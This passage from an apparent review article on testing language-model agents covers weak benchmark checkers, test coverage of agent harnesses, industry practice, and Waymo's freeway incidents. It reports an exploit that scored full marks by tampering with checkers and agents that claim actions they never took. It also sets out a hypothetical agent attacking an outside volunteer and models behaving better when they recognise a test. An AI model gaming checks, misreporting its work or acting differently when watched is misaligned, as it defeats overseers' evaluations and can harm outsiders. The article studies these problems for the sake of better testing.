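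Cost is another obstacle. The full search by Nguyen and colleagues needed up to 15,000 runs. At SpecOps's average price and speed, that many tests would cost about $11,000 and take 79 days if run one after another, and running them in parallel would save only time. ChainFuzzer diagnoses a failed attempt and repairs the request, which makes more use of each run than random mutation does. This matters more when runs are expensive.

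### Checking the final state

Test results are only as good as the oracle, however the tests are generated. When an agent says it has cancelled a booking, the most direct check is to look in the database. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that this evidence should take priority over the agent's history when both are available, because an agent can easily report a cancellation it never made.

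A database comparison can still pass wrong work if it compares too little. Zhang and colleagues audited official checkers using attempts known to be right or wrong, much as mutation testing plants faults to see whether a test suite detects them. On τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the checkers for 57 of 146 tasks were too weak. For 24 of those tasks, the database comparison passed an agent that had done nothing. This can happen, for example, when the right response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 checkers gave full marks to an incomplete solution.

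Checkers also sometimes mark correct work as failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of "fail" verdicts on agents that operate a computer. In 14% of the audited failures on the OSWorld benchmark, the checkers missed a valid alternative solution. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research, nine of 168 runs were wrongly marked as failures.

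More runs cannot correct a checker's errors. If a checker randomly fails one in 20 correct runs, an agent that is always correct has only a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row. Perhaps more often, the checker rejects the same valid solution every time, so the agent appears unable to do a task it can do.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that the researchers found in their own checkers for programming tasks. Twenty-four made the checkers reject correct work, and only two made them accept incorrect work. One of those two was serious because it gave full marks to a program that was supposed to simulate fluid flow but did not. The program evaluated formulas printed in the specification and set one of the required error measurements to zero. For 27 of the 28 defects, the researchers had first blamed the model.

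An agent may also be able to interfere with its checker. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three programming benchmarks, because the checkers ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify and accepted the output without verifying it. A checker can also fail to run without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports such a case, in which the scores looked like any others. Running every checker on a correct solution and on an empty one would expose many of these faults with little effort.

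### Checking rules on the history

Some requirements can't be checked from the final state, only from the trace, which shows the order of the agent's steps. A customer-service agent may have to ask for confirmation before it issues a refund, and the database will look the same whether it asked or not. BMW's cloud-diagnosis agent has to study the system's architecture before it reads the error logs, because similar errors occur in many services.

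Rules on the history produce false failures when they are stricter than the task requires. BMW's tyre test specifies the reason for the appointment as "install winter tires". If the comparison is exact, an agent that books the right appointment but writes "winter tyre change" will fail. Yagubyan found that agents repeat their choice of tools more consistently than the inputs they give those tools, which suggests that rules about inputs will produce more false failures than rules about tool choice.

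Kohl and colleagues do not measure how often their rules err. The scripts that Ahmed and colleagues used for comparison give a rough idea of the risk, since only 18% of the bugs the scripts reported were real. Half of the false alarms came from tests in which the script had failed to deliver the instruction, and many of the others came from overly rigid checks. The model that wrote the scripts had seen screenshots of one sample run, but it had to set every step in advance and could not adjust the script during the test.

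The history can also contain false evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical record-keeping, reports that it has written to a patient's record when it has written nothing. The checker accepts this report as proof, so an agent can pass when the record hasn't changed, and nothing inside the benchmark would reveal the error.

### Asking another model to judge

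A model can judge qualities that are hard to put into rules, as SpecOps's Judge did with the unfinished signature. The usefulness of its verdicts depends partly on how common real failures are. Long and colleagues collected 1,000 failed tests of agent frameworks. People had identified 28 of them as genuine bugs and the rest as faulty tests or other harmless cases. The table shows how well different judges separated the bugs from the rest, averaged over five attempts.

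| Judge | Share of the 28 bugs found | False alarms among the other 972 | Share of its reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, given the test and the error | 95% | about 188 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2, given the test and the error | 59% | about 41 | 29% |
| GPT-5.2, also given the documentation | 66% | about 46 | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini, able to investigate | 72% | about 2 | 91% |

The plain GPT-5.2 judge wrongly flagged only about 4% of the harmless cases, but there were so many harmless cases that its false alarms outnumbered the bugs it found by more than two to one. The investigating judge used a smaller model that could search the source code and documentation and run experiments before deciding. It reported a bug only if four separate investigations all agreed.

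The investigating judge's strictness makes it miss more real bugs. On another set of 31 bugs that developers had already fixed, it found 61%, compared with 70% for the plain GPT-5.2 judge and 94% for the plain GPT-5-mini judge. Some of those bugs would have needed elaborate set-ups to confirm. A team that has to read every report may prefer the strict judge, but a lenient judge may be worth the extra reading if the team must not miss a fault.

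This kind of judge also suits frameworks, because it can often settle a question by reading the code. An agent's work is harder to verify, and judges sometimes miss obvious failures. In pilot experiments for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a model judge gave credit for empty outputs and for runs that lacked required files. The benchmark now uses fixed rules to flag suspicious scores and sends them to a model from a different family, which can reduce a score to zero but cannot raise it. This removes undeserved credit but does not correct scores that were too low.

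Another way to use a model is to have it write the checker before any agent attempts the task. The checker is then ordinary code that people can read and that costs little to run. Zhang and colleagues tried this with one model, GLM-5.2, in eight different harnesses, and measured agreement with official verdicts that they had first verified. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

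κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On τ²-bench, kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 for seven general-purpose harnesses and reached 0.79 for Veritas, which was designed for the purpose. If half of all attempts should pass, 0.79 means agreement on about 89% of them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks not used to develop Veritas, its kappa was only 0.47, or about 73% agreement on the same assumption. When the harnesses did produce a working checker, its mistakes were mostly rejections of correct work.

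Veritas's instructions sensibly have the checker judge whatever it can from the final state and consult the history only for what the state cannot show. If no available evidence bears on a requirement, the checker must declare it unchecked instead of inventing a test for it.

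## How much testing agent developers do

Developers can now generate tests for language-model agents and check the results in several ways, but they may not do so. The most direct way to find out is to run the tests that developers wrote for real agents and measure how much of the agents' code those tests exercise.

### Ten agents and their own tests

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the tests of ten open-source agents. They started with agents studied in earlier research and kept those with at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, an official release in the previous 18 months and a test suite they could run. From these they chose ten agents with a mix of purposes, such as fixing bugs and controlling a web browser. The agents range in size from SWE-agent, with about 13,000 lines of code, to OpenClaw, with 851,000.

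An agent without working tests could not enter this sample, so the typical open-source agent probably has thinner tests than these ten.

Xiong and colleagues paid special attention to the part of the harness that depends on the model's output. They found it with a program that marks every place where the harness calls a model and then follows the reply through the code. If a line stores the reply in a variable, any line that reads the variable depends on the model, as does any line that runs only when the variable has a certain value. The program repeats this until it finds no more dependent lines. In a typical harness, the line that looks up the tool named in the model's reply depends on the model, while the line that sets up the session does not, because it runs no matter what the model replies.

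On average, this model-dependent code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, probably because the harness has to check each reply and branch on the result. The researchers planted faults in this code. The table shows how much of the code the developers' tests covered and how many of the faults they detected.

| Agent | Lines covered, model-dependent code | Lines covered, whole project | Branches covered, model-dependent code | Branches covered, whole project | Mutation score, model-dependent code |
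|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8% | 72.0% | 83.1% | 61.3% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68.1% | 57.3% | 62.2% | 48.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 56.7% | 59.7% | 50.6% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 54.9% | 66.7% | 53.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 53.9% | 58.7% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 35.1% |
| SWE-agent | 44.8% | 58.5% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 24.1% |
| Browser Use | 28.3% | 37.5% | 25.5% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
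| PR-Agent | 27.1% | 37.9% | 25.8% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7% | 25.8% | 11.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5.4% | 20.8% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Average | 44.3% | 49.5% | 41.2% | 36.8% | 33.6% |

The tests missed about two thirds of the planted faults. In 38% of cases no test ran the altered code, and in another 26% a test ran it but did not fail. When the tests did run the altered code, they detected the fault only a little more than half the time.

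### Whether developers neglect the model-dependent code

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model-dependent code gets too little attention for such a critical part of an agent. Their figures are mixed on whether it gets less than the rest of the code. Its line coverage is lower than the whole project's in eight of the ten agents, but its average branch coverage is higher, at 41% against 37%. Branch coverage is higher in six agents, and the gap is less than two percentage points in the other four. Without Kimi Code, the average would still be higher, at 37% against 34%.

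The project totals include the model-dependent code. Without it, tests cover about 52% of lines and 36% of branches. Branch coverage is probably the better guide, because a lot of ordinary code, such as the lines that load settings, may run whenever a test starts the program. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that most of these projects are thinly tested than that developers neglect the model-dependent code in particular. Code that handles unpredictable replies arguably deserves better tests than the rest, but that is a judgement about priorities.

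The figures also don't show that agents lag behind conventional software, because Xiong and colleagues did not measure any conventional projects to compare with the 44%. A fair comparison would need conventional open-source projects of similar size, age and popularity, measured with the same tools. Other software that has grown as quickly might do no better.

Kimi Code's tests run 93% of its model-dependent lines, so high coverage of an agent's harness is possible. Xiong and colleagues found that those tests use reusable helpers that build realistic model replies, scripted stand-ins for whole exchanges with a model, and local servers that imitate the model's provider. OpenClaw's developers also use many stand-ins, but in a less organised way, so anyone testing a distant branch has to rebuild most of the set-up. This is a plausible explanation for OpenClaw's lower coverage, though the projects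 also differ in other ways, and OpenClaw has five times as much code.

The researchers also took a random sample of 700 decision points in the model-dependent code. Half of them never ran during the tests, and only a quarter had every outcome tested. Code that handles the model's requests for tools had the best coverage, with every outcome tested at 38% of decision points, compared with 18% for code that recovers from errors and 14% for code that coordinates the agent's work.

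The low figure for error recovery is worrying, although it comes from only 51 decision points. In Winikoff and Cranefield's analysis, failure recovery vastly increased the number of paths, and ordinary runs seldom exercise it fully. Tests with fixed tool replies could do this with little effort, since a tester can make any tool fail on demand.

### Having a model write the missing tests

In the same paper, Xiong and colleagues present HarnessTester, which looks for model-dependent code that existing tests miss and has a language model write tests for it. The main difficulty is that a made-up model reply must have the form the harness expects. If a test leaves a required field out of a tool request, for example, the harness may fail for a reason that would never arise in use. HarnessTester therefore prompts the model to respect such requirements, which the researchers call contracts. The model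 can also look up the definition of any function or data type it needs to imitate.

The researchers ran HarnessTester for two hours on each project with GPT-5-mini, an inexpensive model. Average line coverage of the model-dependent code rose by 26 percentage points, to about 70%. In GPT Researcher it rose from 11% to 79%. A cheap model did this in two hours, so the original coverage seems to reflect a lack of effort more than the difficulty of testing this code. Gains in mutation score varied more. SWE-agent's score rose by 43 points, but OpenClaw's rose by only 0.4 because the new tests detected just 185 more of its 46,967 planted faults.

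Planted faults may not resemble real ones, so Xiong and colleagues also collected 250 bugs that developers had fixed in the ten agents. They told each test generator which function or class contained the bug, but did not describe the bug. A generator got credit if its test failed on the old version, passed on the repaired one and exposed the same bug the developers had fixed.

| Test generator | Bugs found, out of 250 | False alarms |
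|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
| HarnessTester without the help on contracts | 15 | 5 |
| Best existing generators (CoverUp for Python, Qodo Cover for TypeScript) | 2 | 0 |

The help on contracts clearly matters, since it nearly tripled the number of bugs found. The comparison with the existing generators is less telling because their main purpose is to raise coverage, not to expose bugs. And HarnessTester missed 83% of the bugs even when told where to look. (The researchers had left out any bug that the project's own tests could expose, so the experiment can't show whether HarnessTester finds more bugs than developers' tests do.)

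HarnessTester did better on current versions of the agents, where the researchers aimed it at 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 bugs for about $82 in total, and 88 of them were previously unknown. The researchers could not report 11 of the 88 because they were in Roo Code, whose developers had closed the project to new reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the remaining 77, or 90%.

One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, which controls a web browser and saves a history of its actions. Before saving, it replaces passwords and other secrets with a placeholder. The code did this for plain text and simple lists, but not for a list inside another list, so a secret in a table of form entries was saved unmasked. A developer could have caught this with an ordinary test that needed no model.

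Projects with better test coverage did not consistently have fewer bugs. HarnessTester found five bugs in Kimi Code, which had the best coverage, 11 in Roo Code, which had the second-best, and seven in GPT Researcher, which had the second-worst. This is too few projects to rule out a relationship, but it is a reason not to treat a project's coverage as a measure of its reliability.

### What the tests check

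Coverage figures do not show what developers meant to check. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests themselves. The researchers collected 15,964 tests from 39 frameworks and 110,891 from 439 applications built with such frameworks, then classified random samples of 377 and 382 tests by hand.

Among framework tests, 30% checked tools, databases and similar supporting code, compared with 39% of application tests. In each group, only about 5% checked the model, and about 1% checked prompts, the written instructions that developers give it. Very few tests used methods designed for variable output. About 1% of application tests used another model to judge the result, and even fewer reduced the randomness of the model's word choice.

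Hasan and colleagues contrast the 5% with conventional machine-learning projects, where developers devote 24% to 30% of their testing to the model. But those developers often train the model themselves, while most agent developers use another company's model. Programmers who use a commercial database don't usually test the database either. The figure for prompts is harder to excuse, because developers write the prompts themselves and a prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next.

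Hasan and colleagues may also have missed some relevant testing, because they counted only functions in Python files whose names begin with "test_". They would not have counted a separate script that runs the agent on 50 typical tasks and scores the results, although such a script tests the model and the prompts together.

The sample of application tests also represents a few large projects better than typical ones. Ten applications contained about 70% of all the tests, and the researchers sampled each application in proportion to its number of tests, so those ten supplied roughly 70% of the sample. Many small projects must have supplied none.

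How Hasan and colleagues chose their applications gives a better indication of what ordinary projects do. After removing copies, one-person projects and projects with little activity, they had 1,144. Of these, 439 had at least two files that followed the naming rule for tests, and the other 62% had one or none, though some may have named their tests differently. Among the more popular frameworks, 41 of 46 had at least one test file.

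Hasan and colleagues compare agents with conventional software only in how developers write tests. Between 23% and 27% of agent tests check how the code handles errors or bad input, compared with 8% in conventional software. Between 26% and 29% run the same test on several inputs, compared with 9%. Agent developers look more careful on these measures, but the conventional figures come from separate studies of other projects, and these percentages don't measure how many tests a project has or how much of its code the tests cover.

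### Security tests and evaluations

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code, settings and documentation of 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars. They recorded which kinds of test each project contained, not just unit tests.

| Kind of test | Projects that have it, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87%) |
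| Tests of security or safety | 95 (61%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (50%) |
| Prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 (5%) |

Half of the projects therefore have some way to test what the model chooses to do. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has evaluations that check whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools. Browser Use has security tests to confirm that the agent cannot open forbidden websites, even when someone disguises the address.

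The last row of the table concerns attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Only eight of the 157 projects have tests for such attacks, although in 148 the model can choose commands that alter the computer the agent runs on. Dai and colleagues found that 137 of those 148 require approval or authorisation for at least some actions, and 103 can confine commands to a restricted environment. Without tests, though, developers may not discover that a protection fails or that the agent can run the same command by another route.

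*Tangent*, a 2026 study of tests in open-source agent projects, counted individual tests instead of projects. According to Huo and colleagues, it found that only 7% to 8% of tests cover requirements such as security, performance and resilience, and that most of those are about security. This is compatible with the 61% in the table, because a project counts there if it has just one security test.

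As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, a repository can show that a test exists but not that anyone runs it or acts on the result. Repositories also omit tests that developers keep private. The 157 projects include agents from Google and OpenAI, and such companies may run evaluations they never publish. A missing test is therefore stronger evidence of no testing in a small volunteer project, which has little reason to hide its tests, than in a company's product. Most companies' agents are not open source, so the only way to learn how they are tested is to ask the companies.

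### How companies decide that an agent is good enough

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in a pilot, and ran an online survey. Of the 306 people who gave valid survey answers, 86 had an agent in use or in a pilot.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. The other five had built their own benchmarks, mostly from old support tickets, logs and test cases. Benchmarks for this kind of work are hard to build. One team customises its agent for every client, so a benchmark for one client would not suit the next. Another, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, had no public data and needed months to collect and label its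 own. Feedback from real use also reaches that team slowly, because mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

In the survey, 74% of respondents said that people check the agent's output, 52% that another model judges it and 42% that they use fixed rules. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 74% does not mean that human checking was the main method in three quarters of cases, although the paper's summary suggests it was. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% is 23 people. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the true share could lie between about 57% and 86%.

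Some of the teams interviewed combine these methods. A model rates its confidence in each answer, and an expert reviews the answers with low ratings and a random selection of the others. Other teams limit the harm a mistake can cause. One company's agent investigates faults in its computer systems but can only write a report, and an engineer decides what to change. In the survey, 68% of respondents said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

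If an expert approves every action, the team can accept an agent that is often wrong, as long as the expert notices the mistakes and checking takes less time than doing the work. Such a team isn't careless just because it has no benchmark. But the expert's approval is then part of the system, and the team has little evidence about how the agent would behave without it. A tired or hurried expert may also miss mistakes, and neither the interviews nor the survey measured how often that happens.

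Self-selection probably makes these results look better than is typical. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media, a course and two events about agents. They looked for agents that had reached real users, so their sample mostly excludes teams that gave up because they could not make an agent reliable. Companies also decide whether their staff may give interviews, and a company with embarrassing results has good reason to refuse. The researchers present their findings as evidence of how leading teams work, not as estimates of how common each practice is.

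A survey that recruits strangers may attract people who have never built an agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports a survey of people who build agents for software engineering. Of its 80 valid responses, 55 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers rejected nine other submissions because the answers did not show that the person had built such an agent. They also had respondents rate statements drawn from earlier interviews. This is a good way to test whether others agree with the interviewees, but it is less likely to reveal practices the interviewees never mentioned.

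### Researchers' verdicts in 2009 and 2026

Nguyen complained in 2009 that engineers lacked a structured process and suitable techniques for testing agents. Huo and colleagues reached a partly similar conclusion in 2026. Commercial and open-source platforms now record an agent's reasoning, tool calls and effects on its environment. But these platforms are usually separate from the project's test suite, so a developer who spots a mistake in a trace seldom turns it into an automatic check. Most testing frameworks also offer little help with replaying a failed run or simulating a tool failure.

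The supply of techniques has changed most since 2009, but nobody agrees on when to stop testing. Huo and colleagues report, again from *Tangent*, that developers decide this case by case. Some try the unusual cases they can think of, some review a sample of traces, and some set a failure rate they will accept. Setting a failure rate could be rigorous if the developer ran enough tests to estimate the rate and drew them from realistic use.

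The newer verdict is also based on more measurement, but two of its sources, *Tangent* and the article by Huo and colleagues, share an author, Rangeet Pan. The article also argues for more research of the kind its authors do. Xiong and colleagues provide separate evidence that many harnesses have limited tests.

Huo and colleagues want future measures to cover not only an agent's code but also its behaviour, including which tools it uses in which order, what it has stored in memory and how much its runs vary. Existing counts of lines, branches and test files measure almost none of this, so a project could match Kimi Code's coverage without ever testing whether its agent makes sensible decisions.

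## What came to light only in trials and use

Counts of tests show how much checking developers do before release, but not which failures they miss. Reports from trials and real use can show those failures, one case at a time. The earliest useful reports are about agents that companies built in the 2000s.

### Surprising results in the 2000s

Munroe, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm*, interviewed experts at companies that had built agent systems for uses such as planning oil shipments, exchanging insurance claims and running chilled-water systems for the US Navy. They found these systems hard to validate, partly because agents can behave in unexpected ways, so results "often seem surprising". A tester with no recorded answer to check against has to work out whether a surprising result is a fault or a discovery.

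The company Eurobios simulated a cardboard-box factory to help its managers improve production schedules. The simulated stock levels often differed from those in the warehouse because workers had been changing delivery dates for some customers without telling management. Tests against the documented process could not have revealed this, because the documents were wrong.

The simulation also read live data from the company's databases at several steps. The data kept changing, so a developer who noticed something odd could not repeat the run to find the cause. Eurobios found some problems only when it ran the simulation, and concluded that extra time spent on design was wasted beyond a certain point.

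Another company, Agent Oriented Software, built simulated soldiers for the UK Ministry of Defence. The soldiers' decisions changed with tiredness or caffeine, and they were harder to test because nobody could check them in real combat. The developers instead compared the results with those of older models that researchers had validated in experiments with people. This is sensible, but it would miss any error that the old and new models share.

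Munroe and colleagues wrote their paper to help companies adopt agents, and they relied mostly on the suppliers' experts, who had little reason to dwell on failures. Most of the systems only advised people, so a human scheduler, for example, could ignore a strange recommendation. The interviews therefore give little evidence of what would have happened if the agents had acted alone.

### Ten scenarios at Daimler

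Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues (2008), in *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes*, describe what made it hard to test the Daimler workflow for which Winikoff and Cranefield later counted over a trillion paths. The workflow managed requests to change a car's design, from the first proposal to the decision and its implementation. Burmeister and colleagues tested a three-month prototype that was not in daily use.

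The model had 60 goals to achieve, 10 conditions to maintain (such as meeting a deadline), 85 plans and about 100 context variables. Context variables record facts about the situation, such as how urgent the change is. For example, the agent had three plans for finding the person responsible for a request, and chose between them by checking who had started the request and whether anyone had named a leading car series.

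The team tested ten scenarios. Some were ordinary variants of the process, and others needed flexibility that Daimler's existing system lacked. Testing effort grew noticeably with the model's size and the number of scenarios, because a single model had to handle all ten. If a developer tightened a plan's condition to make one scenario work, the agent might choose the wrong plan in another. Setting one variable to "true" could activate many goals, start some plans and make the agent skip other goals. Some plans also switched goals off and on again, and the goal diagram did not show these connections.

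Ten scenarios are a tiny sample of what such an agent could meet. Even if each of the 100 variables had only two values, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Most would never arise or would make no difference, but the team had no tool to identify the ones that mattered. Burmeister and colleagues asked for automated testing and for better ways to analyse dependencies.

They also found that the same model behaved differently on another agent platform because the two platforms interpreted some conditions differently, which meant more testing. A team that replaces the language model inside a harness today faces a similar problem, but has no specification to explain the differences.

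The account is credible, since one of its authors worked for the company that supplied the new platform and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties. However, it gives no figures for the hours spent on testing, and testing effort grows with size in conventional software too. It attributes the difficulty to conditions that depend on one another across the whole model, but does not show that a conventional workflow program for the same job would have been easier to test.

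### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Both of those accounts come from development projects. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, has far more experience of real use. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones.

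Waymo had known about this problem since April. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes the spring incidents and the repair.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction |
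| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software on all its driverless cars |
| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic |

The November closure therefore involved a situation that Waymo already knew it needed to test. The company had restricted freeway driving twice, looked for the causes, changed the software and recalled 3,871 vehicles, but the failure still recurred.

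The recall report gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second resembles the fault in Nguyen's cleaning robot, which hit obstacles because recharging took priority over avoiding them. A car could pass one test for avoiding hazards and another for respecting closures, and still fail when it steered towards the cones to avoid a hazard.

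The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. A repair like this can work at the closures that prompted it but fail at others with different signs or cones. The software also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Patrol cars can hold back traffic where there are no roadworks, so that improvement might not have applied on Interstate 280.

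Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and no vehicles collided (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It still stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). News of two more recalls came ten days after the DMV's order. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) links them to closed freeway lanes and to traffic directed by hand.

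Calculating a failure rate from these incidents requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The 13 wrong entries before the repair would be a rate of 1.3% if the cars met 1,000 closures in that period, but 0.013% if they met 100,000.

The incidents were also probably not independent. Of the 16 entries into construction zones in the table, 15 happened on three days. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. Human drivers seldom make the same mistake one after another at the same closure. The 16 entries are therefore weaker evidence about closures in general than 16 independent failures would be.

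### How the average can be so good

On its *Safety Impact* page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

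These figures are compatible with the trouble on the freeways, most simply because they cover only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison there.

The figures also count only crashes, so a car that drives at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone just adds miles to the record. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the spring incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised the injury rate even if Waymo had included freeways.

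A rare danger would also barely change an average over so many miles. Suppose Waymo had included freeways and each of the 13 spring entries had injured somebody. The total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 195, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%. Serious injuries are a more sensitive measure because there are few of them. Waymo's figures imply about three serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Thirteen more would have cut the reduction from 95% to about 72%.

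Waymo produced these figures itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. The human crash rates come from police records. Waymo's researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles.

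Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment is questionable and affects the result, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The rate of crashes in which an airbag inflates, which Waymo does not adjust this way, is also 82% lower.

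TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets is therefore strong, at least for injuries, though Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths. This evidence doesn't contradict the DMV, which was judging whether driverless cars should share freeways with road crews. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly, and more miles on city streets would do little to show that.

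### Tests that can reach real people

Waymo's failures happened in service, but a test can also cause harm if the agent can reach people outside the test. In a hypothetical example, a tester gives a language-model agent internet access and asks it to break into a practice computer. The agent decides that the easiest way in is through a free program on that computer, and it sends malicious code to the volunteer who maintains the program.

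The tester would have had a good reason to allow internet access, since an agent's behavior online can't be observed without it. The tester might also have switched off the agent's safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. But if ordinary customers' requests pass through those safeguards, the episode would not show how often customers' agents would do the same.

A single episode like this would refute a claim that the agent never attacks outsiders, but it could not show how often the agent would do so, or why. The most obvious innocent explanation is that the agent took the volunteer for part of the exercise, where an attack would hurt nobody.

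The tester could check this by replaying the scenario in a closed copy of the environment and telling the agent that the volunteer is a real person with no connection to the test. If the agent attacked just as often, that would weaken the innocent explanation but not rule it out. The agent might not believe the statement, since an exercise could easily claim that everything in it is real.

Asking the agent whether such an attack would be harmful is safer, but it could give false reassurance, because an agent might answer correctly and still carry out the attack during a task. This is a good reason to test agents by having them act, even though it costs more and is riskier than a questionnaire.

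### When an agent recognises the test

The tester might replay the scenario with a newer model that attacks less often but more often states in its output that it is being tested. The fall in attacks is good news if the newer model is less prone to harming outsiders, but much less reassuring if the model attacked less because it registered the scenario as a test.

An overall attack rate cannot separate these explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attacks in 20% of the runs in which it does not mention a test and in 2% of those in which it does. If it mentions a test in 10% of runs, the overall rate is

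0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

Now suppose that a newer model mentions a test in 60% of runs but otherwise behaves exactly as before. The overall rate falls to

0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

The attack rate has halved, but the newer model is just as likely as the old one to attack when it does not mention a test. In real use there is no test to recognise, so the newer model might be no safer.

Reporting the runs in which the model mentions a test separately from the others would help, but only partly. A model may suspect a test without saying so. The attack itself may also prompt it to say that it is being tested, for instance because an unusually easy target looks like bait. The two groups of runs would then differ in more than the model's suspicion.

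A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes what the model believes, for example by telling it in half of the runs that the target is real. A model that believes it is being tested might attack more often because it expects nobody to get hurt, or less often because it believes somebody is watching. Testers therefore cannot assume that an artificial test always makes an agent look safer, or always less safe.

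Real people can get hurt when an agent is tested in a realistic environment, though such tests give better evidence of how it will behave in use. An artificial environment protects people, but the agent may recognise it. The simulated soldiers posed a similar problem in 2006, because their developers could not stage a battle to check the model. The indoor driving experiments showed that simulated roads also differ from real ones, because their sensor data and physics are imperfect. A language model can also behave differently because it recognises that the setting is artificial.

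While Waymo's driverless cars are off the freeways, the company continues to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel. This is a compromise, since the cars drive on real roads but a person can take over before a mistake causes a collision. Testers could similarly let a language-model agent work with real information but hold back each message or code submission until a person approves it. In the invented example, that would keep the malicious code from reaching the volunteer.

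A specialist in a self-driving car can let it drive normally until something goes wrong, but holding back an agent's messages changes what happens next. A volunteer who never receives a message can't reply to it, so the tester has to invent a reply or end the run. An invented reply may reveal to the agent that it is being tested, and if the run ends, the tester won't see what the agent would have done next.

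Replaying a known incident avoids some of this, because the tester already knows how the real environment responded, at least up to the point where the new run diverges from the original. Such replays may become less useful over time. If the tester publishes an account of the incident, developers may include it in the training data of later models. If a later model then does not attack in the same scenario, the reason may be that its behavior has improved or that its training data described this test.
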